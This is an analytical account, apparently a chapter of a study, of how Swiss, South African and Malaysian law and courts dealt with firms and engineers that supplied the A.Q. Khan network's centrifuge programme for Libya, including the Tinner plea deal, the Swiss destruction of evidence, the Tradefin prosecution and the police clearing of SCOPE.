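Swiss export rules had once been much looser. Wagner (2025), in *3 Lessons From Switzerland’s Weak Punishment of Nuclear Smugglers*, writes that the vacuum-valve maker VAT supplied components for uranium enrichment with the approval of the Swiss government, which reasoned that only complete centrifuges were prohibited. Wagner's piece, a blog post for an American advocacy group, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, gives no date for the approval and quotes no official document. The claim is plausible for the years before 1984, when the international trigger list still had little on centrifuge parts. If the claim is right, a Swiss firm could lawfully sell Khan valves that were obviously meant for enrichment.

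On 13 December 1996 Switzerland enacted two laws that covered far more. The Goods Control Act deals with dual-use items, and an annex to its ordinance lists gas centrifuges and components specially designed for enrichment. Marco Tinner later told prosecutors that his early deliveries fell outside this list because they were not made of the materials it specified. The ordinance applies only when goods cross the Swiss border. The *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010) of the parliamentary oversight committees (Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen der eidgenössischen Räte) points out that anyone in Switzerland may therefore keep centrifuge drawings at home.

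The other law was the *Federal Act of 13 December 1996 on War Material*, or War Material Act. Article 33 punishes people who make, export or broker war material without a licence, with up to ten years in prison in serious cases. Article 34 sets a prison term of one to ten years for anyone who promotes the manufacture of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Prosecutors can therefore use Article 34 against someone who trained technicians or copied drawings, without having to show that a particular part was on a list.

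Article 34 also applies to Swiss citizens and residents who act abroad, if the act violates an international agreement binding on Switzerland. In its judgment on the Tinners, *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (2012), Switzerland's federal criminal court (the Bundesstrafgericht) found this condition unclear. The NPT addresses only states, so it is hard to see how an engineer could violate it. The court still convicted the family on counts that covered work in Dubai, Turkey and Malaysia.

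### The family's work for the network

Friedrich Tinner began dealing with Khan in the 1970s and supplied key equipment for Pakistan's programme, according to Albright and Rietz in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*. Both attended the trial, and their institute had earlier helped the Swiss prosecutors.

In late October 1998, five months after Pakistan's nuclear tests, Friedrich and Urs met Khan and his manager Tahir to plan new work. According to the minutes, the Tinners would take on training, and the partners would look into buying machinery that could make all the parts for 2,000 "machines" a year. Friedrich later conceded that "machines" probably meant centrifuges but insisted that the family had not assumed this at the time.

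He contributed his contacts and his knowledge of valves. Marco ran the family's companies and handled the paperwork. Urs went to Dubai, where he set up a workshop and trained technicians. The family also redrew centrifuge drawings and sent machine tools to Turkey and to the Malaysian factory where Urs later worked. It made 1,382 valves but delivered only some of them. An official expert traced 22.5 million Swiss francs in the accounts of the family and its companies to Tahir's orders between 1996 and October 2002. About 9.3 million francs of that was paid to suppliers.

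All three men said they had understood the purpose late or only in part. Urs told German investigators that he began to suspect Libya when an electrician on one of his courses let slip that he lived there. Marco admitted that Tahir had told him in 1997 to use code names. In December 2000 Friedrich had digitised a diagram of 5,832 centrifuges linked to enrich uranium to 90 per cent, far beyond what a power reactor needs. The judges had no doubt that the men had acted intentionally, mainly because the family had known of Khan's bomb tests in 1998.

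Centrifuges can also make reactor fuel, so the court had to consider whether Libya's plant was meant for weapons. A specialist from Urenco, the European enrichment company, examined the seized parts and plans and ruled out any other use. The judges added that a country with Libya's reserves of fossil fuel would hardly have chosen the expensive route of nuclear power. Tahir, whom Swiss prosecutors questioned by telephone, said all the contractors had known the goods were for Libya's centrifuge programme. But the judges found no record in the files that either man had been formally sworn in, so neither statement legally counted as expert evidence or testimony. This mattered little once the Tinners confessed, but in a contested trial their lawyers could have attacked both statements.

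### The contract with the CIA

On 18 June 2003, less than four months before the seizure of the BBC China, the Tinners made a $1 million contract with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company. Friedrich told the court that the CIA also paid a daily rate, fees and money for special jobs. Albright and Rietz report that one of the payments for special jobs was for valves that the family had made for the network and could no longer sell to it.

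Accounts differ on when the Tinners began cooperating with the CIA. Friedrich said that he made the first contact and later brought in his sons, and his answers suggested that the cooperation began in 2003. According to press reports, Urs was working with the CIA from about 2000 or 2001. If those reports were right, the CIA already knew about much of the work for which Switzerland prosecuted Urs while he was doing it. Urs mostly avoided the subject in court.

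The cooperation was itself an offence under Swiss law. The criminal code forbids performing certain acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil (Article 271) and spying on one foreign state for another (Article 301). These provisions protect Swiss neutrality and applied to the American agents as well as to the family. Because these offences are political, prosecutors need the government's permission to pursue them.

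### The investigation and the refusal of August 2007

In 2004 the IAEA gave the Swiss authorities the names of two companies and 15 people it suspected of dealing in nuclear material with Iran and Libya, according to Swissinfo's *Tinner assistant acquitted in nuclear smuggling case*. American officials vouched for the Tinners in private meetings, hoping to prevent an investigation. The economics ministry's export-control officials and the domestic intelligence service reported the family anyway, and on 13 October federal prosecutors opened proceedings against the brothers under Article 34. The prosecutors added Friedrich the following August.

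German police had arrested Urs on 8 October 2004, and Germany extradited him in May 2005. Swiss police arrested his father and brother that September. Friedrich was released within five months, but the brothers remained in custody until the winter of 2008–09 because judges thought they might flee. The European Court of Human Rights later found that their detention was reasonable and that the prosecutors had acted quickly enough, according to *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland, 2011).

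Between December 2004 and October 2007, the Swiss authorities sent 22 requests for mutual legal assistance to 17 states by the court's count, or 18 by the prosecutors'. Through these requests, investigators obtained documents and computer data and were able to question witnesses abroad. The United States, which knew more than any other country about the family's last months in the network, did not help. In return for the help they received, the Swiss sent evidence to Germany and South Africa, which used it in their own trials.

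In April and October 2006 the prosecutors asked for permission to prosecute the work for foreign intelligence services too. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, refused both requests on 29 August 2007. The refusal was within its legal powers, and it meant that no Swiss court would try the CIA's agents or rule on what the Tinners had done for them. The Article 34 case against the family could continue, and the prosecutors needed the seized files for it.

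### The order to destroy the files

On 12 July 2006 the American attorney general told the Swiss justice minister, Christoph Blocher, that the Tinner files contained designs for nuclear weapons. On 14 November 2007 the Federal Council secretly ordered the police to destroy everything investigators had seized from the family, including all copies. The IAEA supervised the destruction, which ended in June 2008. According to Albright and Rietz, the government destroyed about 900,000 files from more than 80 computer drives.

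Blocher's department argued that the designs could spread and that Switzerland, as a non-nuclear-weapon state, had obligations under international law. It also wrote that the United States was pressing Switzerland to hand over the data or destroy it completely. The department told the Federal Council that if the data were destroyed, the prosecution would lose most of its evidence and would probably have to end, but it ranked security and foreign policy above the interest in a proper trial.

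Parliament's control delegation (Délégation des Commissions de gestion), six members who oversee intelligence and other secret state business, investigated and reported its findings in *Affaire Tinner* (2009). The Federal Council had relied on its emergency powers under the constitution, which require a measure to be urgent, indispensable and proportionate. The delegation saw no urgency, because the designs had been in Swiss custody for 16 months without a serious security alert and the government could still have guarded them better. The government had destroyed everything because officials had not sorted the dangerous papers from the rest in time.

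The delegation also found that Switzerland had an alternative to surrender or destruction. The Americans had suggested placing the weapon designs with a recognised nuclear power, on conditions that would have guaranteed Swiss prosecutors access to them. The Federal Council never discussed this offer. When it weighed the interests at stake, it also named no concrete harm to Swiss foreign policy that only total destruction could have prevented. The delegation concluded that the order was disproportionate.

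Some also suspected that the designs were a pretext. In the chronicle *Année politique suisse*, Hirter records the allegation that the CIA had demanded the destruction to protect its informants. Claude Janiak, the head of the delegation, said without elaborating that the government had acted under pressure, according to Swissinfo's *Cabinet slammed in nuclear secrets case*. IAEA experts had identified real weapon designs in the files, but concern about designs cannot explain why the government also destroyed the family's accounts. The failure to sort the papers explains this only in part, because the department had had more than a year to do so. American pressure is well documented, but it has not been proven that the main purpose was to protect informants.

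The government had not told the delegation about the order, although the delegation exists to supervise such secret decisions. The delegation found out in February 2008 by asking the justice department, but still did not learn that the order covered all the evidence. The Federal Council must now report such emergency orders to the delegation within 24 hours, according to the Swiss Parliament's *Control Delegation* page.

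### The copies in the archive

On 16 December 2008 the prosecutor in charge of the case came across 39 binders in his office's archive. They held police copies of seized documents, attached to a May 2006 investigation report. The police had made the extra set to save the prosecutors photocopying, and everyone had forgotten it. The binders contained 103 pages of weapon designs, or 58 without duplicates, along with papers on enrichment and a binder about the family's work for the Americans.

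The government could now reconsider the matter, with far fewer documents to sort. An IAEA expert went through the binders in three days in March 2009. But the head of the Federal Office of Justice forbade prosecutors to tell the examining magistrate, the judge preparing the case for trial, that the binders existed. The magistrate learned of them on 1 April, when the public did. He received 24 of the 39 binders in May.

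The government relied on the NPT for the rest, interpreting it as forbidding Switzerland to possess weapon designs. The IAEA took a more qualified view in its answer of 10 June 2009, saying that a non-nuclear-weapon state should in principle not hold such documents, but that its reason for acquiring them mattered. Switzerland had to restrict access strictly, the IAEA said, and could no longer justify keeping the designs once they had served their purpose, when destroying them would be the safest course. An IAEA expert told Janiak in July that Switzerland could use the designs in a prosecution. The IAEA saw no treaty obstacle to keeping the enrichment papers.

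On 24 June the Federal Council decided to destroy the designs anyway and replace the pages with descriptions. The federal criminal court objected that the descriptions might not be enough for a fair trial. Two weeks later it told the magistrate to use force if necessary. On 9 July he searched federal police premises with help from Bern cantonal police and left with a safe that he believed held the keys to the files.

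The justice department warned that whoever obtained the pages could build weapons and endanger millions of lives. The IAEA's expert thought the pages did not contain everything a builder would need. In the annual report of the Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen, the delegation did not dispute the danger but held that existing criminal procedure allowed judges to keep the designs secret and safe during a trial. It added that a sovereign state ought to be able to store fewer than a hundred pages. The government in fact postponed the destruction and kept the pages, apparently without incident, until March 2013, after the Tinners' convictions had become final.

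By then Switzerland had shown how little a criminal statute achieves when the government has other interests in the result. Article 34 covered what the family had done, and the police held both the suspects and their papers. The Federal Council was still able to remove most of the evidence from the case with a single secret decision. The case continued because the Council did not control everyone involved. The magistrate opened his investigation in March 2008 despite the order, parliament exposed what had happened, and the courts backed the magistrate. They could use copies held in Switzerland and abroad, but the binders survived only because of an oversight.

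### The plea of September 2012

In November 2011 the prosecutors agreed to the Tinners' request for an accelerated procedure, in which the accused admit the facts, both sides agree on a sentence, and judges accept or reject the whole agreement. The prosecutors dropped other charges as time-barred but kept the charge of promoting the manufacture of nuclear weapons and a forgery charge against Marco, who had invented two orders to explain payments to his bank.

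Prosecutors charged the Tinners only for conduct up to 18 June 2003, the date of the CIA contract. Without the destroyed files, they could not establish what the family had done after that date, so they assumed in its favour that it had been working against proliferation.

On 25 September 2012 the Bundesstrafgericht approved the deal. The table compares each man's sentence with the time he had already spent in custody and the prison term the judges would have thought right for the offences he admitted.

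| | Already in custody | Sentence | Term the judges thought right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedrich | About 5 months | 24 months, suspended | Clearly more than 5 years |
| Marco | About 41 months | 41 months | 5 years |
| Urs | About 50 months | 50 months | 5 years |

Friedrich also received a financial penalty of 70,200 francs, and Marco a smaller one. AFP's *Switzerland sentences three in Libyan nuclear case* (2012) reported that all three went free. Albright and Rietz give Marco's term as 2.4 years. This must be a slip, because the judgment and AFP both give 41 months, about 3.4 years.

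The judges were openly unhappy with the agreement, which gave Friedrich the mildest prison term although they regarded him as the leading figure. Unlike the prosecutors, they refused to treat the work for the CIA as a reason for leniency. The law provides leniency for offenders who make amends voluntarily and selflessly, but the judges thought the Tinners had acted mainly for money and out of fear of the consequences of refusing. They also noted that the family had never reported the network to the Swiss authorities. The judges could not determine whether the family had helped to expose or even sabotage Libya's programme, because the government had destroyed the records. They wrote that they found this destruction hard to understand.

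The judges accepted the deal because they feared there would otherwise be no convictions. The prosecutors told them that the charges would be considerably difficult to prove in an ordinary trial, and more of the offences would become time-barred before it ended. The judges reasoned that when a conviction was so uncertain, a court could go up to a quarter below the sentence that guilt alone required. Counting the financial penalties, they put the discount at just under 17 per cent for the sons and at no more than 25 per cent for the father.

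Albright and Rietz are more optimistic. They think that enough evidence had resurfaced for a compelling case and that the outcome will deter others. Prosecutors who want a court to approve a deal have reason to stress the risks of a trial, but their doubts are hard to dismiss because the judges had read the surviving files and shared those doubts. The money involved makes the deterrent look even weaker.

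Albright and Rietz report that the judges put the family's total receipts at 25.6 million francs, including 22.5 million from Tahir and 800,000 from the CIA's front company. Asked for a rough account of what he had done with the money, Marco did not answer, saying that the company's books were among the papers the government had destroyed. The judges suspected hidden assets but could not trace them, and the United States had shown no willingness to help. The court confiscated just under 170,000 francs of American money. Of the money from Tahir, it took only a bank account and the proceeds of Urs's car, together worth about 14,500 francs, which it presumed were what remained of Urs's earnings.

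A fourth suspect, an engineer who had developed a control system for centrifuges, did not take part in the deal. Prosecutors said he had played a minor role. In December 2012 they issued a penal order against him for the same offence, promoting the manufacture of nuclear weapons. A penal order is a conviction without trial that stands unless the accused objects. He objected, saying he had designed the system for civilian use. The federal criminal court acquitted him and awarded him 35,000 francs in compensation.

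## South Africa, where the law existed but the factory went unnoticed

Between 2000 and 2003, an engineering firm in Vanderbijlpark, outside Johannesburg, built the piping and control systems for Libya's centrifuge plant. For almost all of that time, South African law made it a crime to manufacture or possess this equipment without a minister's permission. South Africa also belonged to the NSG and, by the end, had an Additional Protocol in force. Unlike the Swiss government, which destroyed evidence its police already held, the South African authorities did not know that the plant existed. They took at least eight months to find it after an American warning about the firm.

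### Two laws and a licensing council

South Africa passed the *Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Act* in 1993, two years after joining the NPT. The act created a council of officials and industry representatives to register, license and inspect controlled goods. The trade minister decides which goods to control, and the act defines goods broadly enough to include data, services and technical assistance. Anyone who holds controlled goods must register with the council. Inspectors may enter premises where they reasonably suspect such goods are kept, and the most serious offences carry up to 15 years in prison.

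As first passed, the act punished people who failed to register but not people who exported goods in breach of a permit notice. Parliament made such exports an offence in October 1996 with the *Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Amendment Act, 1996*.

A separate law, the *Nuclear Energy Act, 1999*, covers specifically nuclear equipment. Most of the Act took effect in February 2000. It describes this equipment in almost the same words as the NPT's export rule, and the energy minister publishes notices declaring what fits the description. Making, possessing or exporting such equipment requires the minister's written authorisation, so the police can act while it is still in a workshop, before it reaches customs.

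Both laws work best against firms that the authorities already know about. If a company neither registers nor applies for a permit, inspectors won't know about it until someone gives them a reason to visit. A draft bill published in the Government Gazette in May 2026 would add a national register of authorised persons to South Africa's Nuclear Energy Act. The register would help inspectors keep track of firms that ask for authorisation, but it would not have revealed the factory in Vanderbijlpark.

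The Additional Protocol did not help either. Blackford explains that South Africa would have had to report exports of the piping systems to the IAEA, but the systems were not among the items whose manufacture a state must declare.

### Engineers from the old weapons programme

South Africa built nuclear weapons under apartheid and dismantled them before apartheid ended in 1994. Johan Meyer, who had worked in the enrichment programme in the 1980s, later founded Tradefin Engineering. Gerhard Wisser, a German who had emigrated to South Africa in the late 1960s, ran the consulting firm Krisch Engineering. Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer, had worked for Wisser since 1978.

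The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, which draws on court papers and police statements, describes Wisser's close work with the apartheid state. According to an affidavit by a South African official, Krisch Engineering imported equipment for the nuclear programme in violation of international sanctions. German authorities revoked the export privileges of another of Wisser's companies after learning what it had shipped to South Africa. Wisser applied for a gun permit in 1984, saying he often carried classified documents. The post-apartheid government was thus expecting Wisser to obey South Africa's export controls after its predecessor had paid him to get around those of other countries.

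The men had foreign customers too. In their charge sheet, as reported in the Mail & Guardian's *SA's nuclear bazaar*, prosecutors allege that Geiges asked Meyer in the late 1980s to make part of an enrichment plant for a client that Meyer later learned was Pakistan. They also allege that Krisch Engineering supplied India with flow meters designed for uranium hexafluoride. Wisser later admitted that he had commissioned three autoclaves, vessels for heating that compound, for Pakistan and exported them in 1995. Breaching a permit notice was not yet an offence under the 1993 act, so the prosecutors presumably relied on another provision for that count.

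### A plant in open view

By Wisser's account, the Libyan job began at a dinner in Dubai in late 1999, although according to the charge sheet he discussed technical details there in July. Tahir, the Khan network's manager, asked whether Wisser's company could make pipework for a client. Gotthard Lerch, an old business contact of Wisser's, was also there and was to check the drawings. Tahir said the pipes were for a refinery in the United Arab Emirates. Wisser told the police that he "couldn't quite believe it" but asked no more questions. He was going through an expensive divorce and wanted the commission, which was about a million dollars or a million euros, depending on the report. His own firm no longer made piping, so he brought in Meyer.

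Meyer took the job without meeting Tahir, who refused to see him. The drawings from Pakistan were so poor that Meyer complained to Wisser, who lent him Geiges to correct them and help supervise the work. The system was meant to feed uranium hexafluoride into the centrifuges, connect them and draw off the enriched product. Meyer's lawyer called it "a work of art". It stood two storeys high in an open part of the workshop, where any visitor could see it, but one without specialist knowledge would have taken it for ordinary industrial piping.

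The Los Angeles Times gives the system's capacity as 1,000 centrifuges, and the charge sheet gives 5,832. The charge sheet's figure is more likely to be right because it matches Friedrich Tinner's diagram.

Two men inspected the work for the customer, in June 2002 according to the charge sheet or in May 2003 according to the Los Angeles Times. They said they were Egyptians, but the prosecutors identified them as Libyans. Meyer gave them a list of questions, including who was to receive the plant, but never got an answer. Soon afterwards he received a payment and told Wisser in alarm that it had come from Libya. Workers took the system apart and packed it into 11 shipping containers in the order the customer would need the pieces.

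### The lathe and the spark gaps

The network also wanted Tradefin to make the centrifuges' rotors. In November 2000 a company in Dubai sent Tradefin a flow-forming lathe, which shapes metal into thin-walled tubes. The lathe was on the NSG's dual-use list and required a South African permit, which nobody obtained. According to Meyer's lawyer, Tradefin gave up on the rotors because the special steel they required was not available in South Africa. Tradefin sent the lathe back to Dubai in December 2001, and American investigators later found it in Libya.

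Blackford writes that South Africa "allowed" Tradefin to export the lathe, but the later charges suggest inattention more than permission. The machine entered and left the country with enough paperwork for police to trace it afterwards, but apparently nobody checked that paperwork against the council's permits. Blackford also points out that the machine was made in Spain, so it passed through at least two NSG member countries before it reached Libya.

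In 2003 another controlled item passed through South Africa to a forbidden user. Asher Karni, a broker, was trying to buy triggered spark gaps for a customer in Pakistan. These fast electrical switches are used in hospital machines that break up kidney stones, but they can also help to detonate nuclear weapons. According to Blackford, Karni first approached a French company, which told him he would need an export licence for Pakistan. He then ordered from an American company and gave South Africa as the destination. The United States required no licence to export them there because South Africa was an NSG member.

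American officials, acting on a tip, had the switches disabled before they left. The South African authorities let the shipment continue to Pakistan, apparently without knowing about the American investigation. Blackford thinks they would probably have let working switches through too. In this case South Africa's good standing made the smuggler's work easier, because it removed the American licence check and South Africa did not apply an effective check of its own. In June 2005 the NSG agreed that suppliers should take a recipient's export controls into account.

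Keith Campbell, an analyst in Pretoria whom Blackford quotes, thought South Africa attracted traffickers because it combined good banks, transport and communications with weak immigration controls and overwhelmed police and courts. The network could therefore manufacture there with little chance that the authorities would notice.

### From the American warning to the raid

In December 2003, two months after the seizure of the BBC China, the United States asked South Africa to investigate evidence that Tradefin had supplied Libya. American investigators in Libya had found the lathe and trade records. The South African police could establish only that Tradefin had imported one lathe and returned it to Dubai, although the containers were stacked in a corner of the factory at the time.

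The inquiry alerted the suspects. Wisser said he urged Meyer to send the steel to a smelter and burn the drawings. According to the charge sheet, Wisser also destroyed evidence at Krisch Engineering and sent Meyer a text message from Dubai: "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all". Meyer refused. He regarded the plant as the property of the customer who had paid for most of it and, according to his lawyer, was proud of it. If he had followed Wisser's advice, the prosecutors would have had little physical evidence.

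German investigators questioned Wisser in August 2004, and he made another statement to the South African authorities. He denied knowing what the plant was for, but the Mail & Guardian's *SA links of nuclear 'kingpin'* (2004) says that what he told them seems to have contributed to the raid on Tradefin.

On 1 September prosecutors, police and inspectors searched the factory with a warrant, according to the South African Council for the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction. They found the 11 containers, which held some 200 tonnes of equipment. The Los Angeles Times reports that they also found five trunks of designs, manuals and photographs, and a videotape showing the inside of Khan's laboratory. The council had the containers taken to Pelindaba, the national nuclear research site, where the IAEA put its own seals on them.

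The council's press release emphasises several months of investigation and cooperation with other countries. South Africa deserves credit for acting once it had enough evidence, but nothing suggests that its own controls would have exposed Tradefin. The lathe had already left the country unnoticed, and Blackford considers it possible or even likely that the containers would have done the same if foreign investigators had not broken up the network.

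### Possession as a second line of defence

Police arrested Meyer on 2 September. Prosecutors charged him under the 1993 act with importing and exporting the lathe without permits. They could not charge him with exporting the piping systems, because these were still in his factory, but the Nuclear Energy Act made it an offence to produce or possess them without the minister's authorisation.

The charge also meant that the prosecutors had to prove less than their German colleagues did against Lerch. Meyer's lawyer could truthfully say that his client had not known the destination, but possessing nuclear equipment without authorisation is an offence wherever the equipment is going. The prosecutors also had the whole system in one place, together with the drawings, which made an innocent explanation of the individual pipes much less convincing.

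Prosecutors still had to answer the claim that nobody at the two firms knew the equipment was nuclear. Wisser and Geiges said they had believed it was for purifying water. The charge sheet mentions a false contract for water-treatment plants in Jordan, signed by a "Professor Tahir". During bail proceedings, a magistrate said the two men's explanation lacked "the ring of truth", given Wisser's experience of the nuclear industry.

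Meyer, who had built the plant, was the best witness against this defence. He stated under oath that he had known the system was for a nuclear plant, and he implicated both men. In return, prosecutors withdrew all three charges against him on 8 September, six days after his arrest, as the Mail & Guardian's *Charges dropped against nuclear accused* (2004) reported. He was never convicted. Wisser claimed that Meyer had received 38 million rand (roughly five million euros) for the job.

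The possession offence let South Africa prosecute people whose goods had never left the country, but it did not help the authorities find those goods. Finding them required trained inspectors, a tip, or customs officers who would have asked in 2001 why an engineering firm was exporting a controlled lathe.

### The attempt to hold the trial in secret

Wisser, Geiges and Krisch Engineering eventually faced ten counts. On 2 May 2007 the prosecutors asked the Pretoria High Court to exclude the press and public from almost all of the trial. They argued that the evidence could teach others how to enrich uranium and that traffickers might try to recruit the experts who testified. Both laws gave the court some power to hold closed hearings, and the accused did not object.

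The Mail & Guardian and three press-freedom organisations opposed the prosecutors' request to close the trial. One of them, the Freedom of Expression Institute, said that even relatives of the accused would have needed the judge's permission to attend (FXI, 2007). Judge Joop Labuschagne rejected the request on 25 May. According to US Embassy Pretoria's *AQ Khan Trial* (2007), he accepted that South Africa had a duty to protect sensitive nuclear information and that he would have to clear the court at times, but found that the prosecutors had made no attempt to separate sensitive from harmless evidence. He also doubted that dual-use items needed secrecy, since manufacturers advertise them openly.

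The prosecutors could apply for secrecy again, one piece of evidence at a time, and the embassy thought that with enough work they might still obtain all they had wanted. The ruling therefore made a trial more laborious but did not force them to choose between a public trial and a plea bargain. The accused reached agreements before the court had heard the evidence.

Critics suspected that the government was protecting itself. Jane Duncan of the Freedom of Expression Institute said the case showed that certain individuals had continued their nuclear activity without a break from apartheid into democracy, which could embarrass the government. After Geiges's plea, the Mail & Guardian's *Nuclear traffic web stays secret* (2008) noted that the prosecutors had earlier been unsympathetic to his requests for a deal. A spokesman for the prosecutors denied that the change had anything to do with the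 ruling on secrecy. Geiges's cancer and Wisser's conviction are enough to explain the change, though they do not rule out that the government was also protecting itself.

The newspaper also reported, citing unnamed sources, that an unidentified customer in Wisser's plea agreement was Iran, whose government was friendly to South Africa. This is doubtful, because the agreement referred only to a country other than Pakistan, and prosecutors had already publicly linked Wisser's offences to Libya.

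### What Wisser and Geiges received

Wisser pleaded guilty to seven counts on 4 September 2007, and the National Prosecuting Authority (2007) set out his sentence the same day. He received ten years' imprisonment, suspended for five years, and three years' correctional supervision, a form of house arrest, for importing and exporting the lathe, manufacturing the Libyan systems and attempting to export them. He received a further five years for the Pakistani autoclaves and another three for forging order forms for vacuum equipment, both suspended.

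Wisser's suspended terms add up to 18 years. US Embassy Pretoria reported that only 15 of those years were suspended and that he would spend the other three under house arrest. According to the prosecutors' figures, the house arrest was in addition to 18 suspended years, and DW's *Nuclear Secrets* (2007) describes the sentence the same way. Wisser would go to prison only if he broke the conditions.

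He also agreed to forfeit 2.8 million euros and six million rand, more than three times the commission he had admitted receiving for the Libyan job. German investigators believed he had earned up to ten times that commission, so he may still have kept much of the money.

Geiges, who was gravely ill, admitted five charges on 5 February 2008. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Nuclear trial* (2008), he received a 13-year sentence, suspended for five years, and gave up 50,000 euros and about 74,000 Swiss francs. He also promised to tell the police everything he knew and to testify in other proceedings.

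### Whether the pleas bought cooperation

The main offences carried up to 15 years each, but under these sentences nobody went to prison for building most of a uranium-enrichment plant, without its centrifuges. South African officials defended the sentences as a way to get information. They told the journalist Mark Hibbs, quoted in BASIC's *Singing about Dr Khan in South Africa*, that Wisser had so far withheld what he knew about the network and would go to jail for about ten years if he did not now disclose it in an affidavit. A suspended sentence can work better than time already being served, because the offender can still avoid prison by cooperating.

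A trial was also expected to take up to three years, and one defendant was too sick to attend. The prosecutors were otherwise well placed to win. They thanked six foreign governments, including the United States and Britain, for evidence or other help. American nuclear experts provided affidavits. The Institute for Science and International Security's *South African Documents* include an affidavit from Tahir, whom the German court could not hear. The IAEA says its expertise was crucial in exposing what Krisch Engineering had been doing. With this much support, the prosecutors could probably have demanded more from Wisser than they did.

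The value of the agreements depends on what the authorities did with the information, and little of that is public. In February 2008 the prosecutors' spokesman would not say where Wisser and Geiges would testify, "if at all". Lerch's trial was the obvious place to use their evidence. But South African officials told Hibbs that they would neither extradite Wisser nor share more about him with Germany until he had disclosed everything to them. They doubted that Germany would prosecute its own suppliers effectively or keep the information confidential, but their refusal helped to weaken the German prosecution.

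## Malaysia, where making the parts broke no export law

South African prosecutors could charge Johan Meyer over equipment that had never left his factory. By February 2004, Malaysian police knew which factory had made the parts on the BBC China, who had ordered them and who had supervised the work, but they concluded that the factory had broken no law. The Inspector General of Police (2004) set out the case in a report on 20 February, the first detailed public account of the Khan network. Blackford notes that the report draws largely on interviews with B.S.A. Tahir, the network's manager, and reads it as an attempt to deflect criticism from Malaysia.

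### An order worth 13 million ringgit

Tahir lived in Dubai, but he had married a Malaysian in 1998 and gained permanent residency in Malaysia. In 2001 he allegedly planned to have centrifuge parts made in Turkey, then changed his mind and approached Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. SCOPE had about 30 permanent staff and machined parts for cars and other equipment. Its parent company, Scomi Group, served the oil industry. A son of Prime Minister Abdullah Ahmad Badawi partly owned SCOPE, according to the Taipei Times (2008).

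Tahir presented the job as making oil and gas components for Dubai. The single order was worth about 13 million ringgit, roughly $3.4 million at the time. Blackford puts SCOPE's share at about 15 per cent of all the components the network wanted to supply to Libya.

Urs Tinner joined the factory as a full-time consultant in April 2002, on Tahir's recommendation, and set up machine tools that his family had supplied. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium bars and tubes from the Singapore subsidiary of Bikar Metal, a German firm. Whenever a component was finished, Tinner took back his drawings, reportedly saying that he was protecting trade secrets. He also erased the copies on the factory's computers. He left in October 2003, the month of the seizure. According to the police, he took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file with him.

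SCOPE's records showed 14 types of component, which it sent to Aryash Trading Company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The police also found a delivery note dated 1 August 2002 for goods addressed to a second Dubai company. SCOPE had redirected these goods to a third company on Tinner's instructions. The note is dated four months before the first of the four shipments, so either it is misdated or SCOPE sent an earlier consignment, and the police did not explain which.

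American and British intelligence officers brought the case to the Malaysian police on 10 November 2003, five weeks after the seizure. Three days later the police briefed the prime minister, who ordered a detailed and transparent investigation. It covered a company linked to him.

### Why the police found no offence

The police wrote that the Atomic Energy Licensing Act, Malaysia's law on nuclear licensing, had no provision for controlling components like those on the ship. This is the strongest part of their case. Blackford reports the finding without disputing it. According to the trade ministry's account, MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010*, the cabinet agreed in October 2005 that existing export controls were insufficient for goods that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. But the police discussed no other Malaysian statute. They believed Tahir had deceived SCOPE, so they might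 at least have considered whether he had committed fraud.

They then said the NPT regulated materials such as uranium and plutonium but had "no control over nuclear equipments such as centrifuge components". This is wrong, because Article III.2 also covers equipment, though it doesn't name specific items.

The treaty's other members had also told Malaysia what they expected. The 1990 and 1995 review conferences recognised the Zangger Committee's work by name, and the 2000 conference called on all parties to adopt national rules for transfers of nuclear and dual-use items. These statements are not legally binding, but they make it hard for Malaysia, a member since 1970, to argue that such exports were not its concern.

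The police also stressed that most of the people in the network came from European countries that belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Malaysia, a prominent member of the Non-Aligned Movement, had not joined the group and had long criticised it as discriminatory. The police's criticism of Europe was fair, given what German and Swiss suppliers had done, but Malaysia could have adopted the same controls in its own law without joining.

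In the same passage, the police argued that Bikar Metal should have told the German government and the IAEA if its aluminium was a controlled item. The aluminium apparently was not controlled, so they considered SCOPE's work on it legitimate. That does not follow, because a workshop can turn uncontrolled metal into a part on the trigger list, and most of the value SCOPE added came from that step.

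Finally, the police noted, correctly, that Malaysia had not signed an Additional Protocol. They added that a protocol would not have covered the seized goods, because these were "basic components and not complete centrifuge unit". Blackford found that the police had misread the protocol. With one in force, Malaysia would not have had to declare the manufacture of SCOPE's components, but it would have had to report their export to the IAEA.

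The duty to declare manufacture covers rotors, so it might have applied to another supplier. Lieggi and Sabatini write in *Malaysia’s Export Control Law* that a second company in Malaysia provided aluminium rotors for the older centrifuge model. The police report does not mention this company.

These errors matter for judging whether Malaysia had done what its treaty partners could expect of it. They would not have helped a prosecutor, who would still have needed a Malaysian statute.

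### What SCOPE knew

The police had found no offence, so they did not need to establish what SCOPE's managers knew, but they cleared the managers anyway. The police thought the managers had believed the order was legitimate business, and that only Tahir and Tinner knew of the arrangements for sending the parts on to Libya. SCOPE's paperwork covered the shipments only as far as Dubai. The parts on the ship were in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo, which a company trying to hide its role would probably not have used.

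The police also showed photographs of the parts to specialists at the Atomic Energy Licensing Board and the national nuclear research institute, who found it difficult to confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. The board said the parts could "easily be fitted into many industrial or home components" and that nobody could tell what they were for without knowing a significant portion of the assembly.

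This supports the machinists, and it would have excused a customs officer who let the boxes through. It is less useful for judging the managers, who had more evidence than photographs. Their customer's consultant removed every drawing and redirected at least one consignment to a different company. A firm protecting honest trade secrets might do the same, so this does not prove that the managers knew, but it should have prompted questions.

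No court tested the evidence. The police relied heavily on Tahir and on SCOPE's staff, who had an obvious interest in saying they had suspected nothing. The American government evidently had doubts, because in January 2009 the State Department imposed sanctions on the chief executive of Scomi Group and on SCOPE's general manager. It lifted the sanctions on the chief executive in 2011. Scomi has always denied wrongdoing.

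### Tahir's detention without charge

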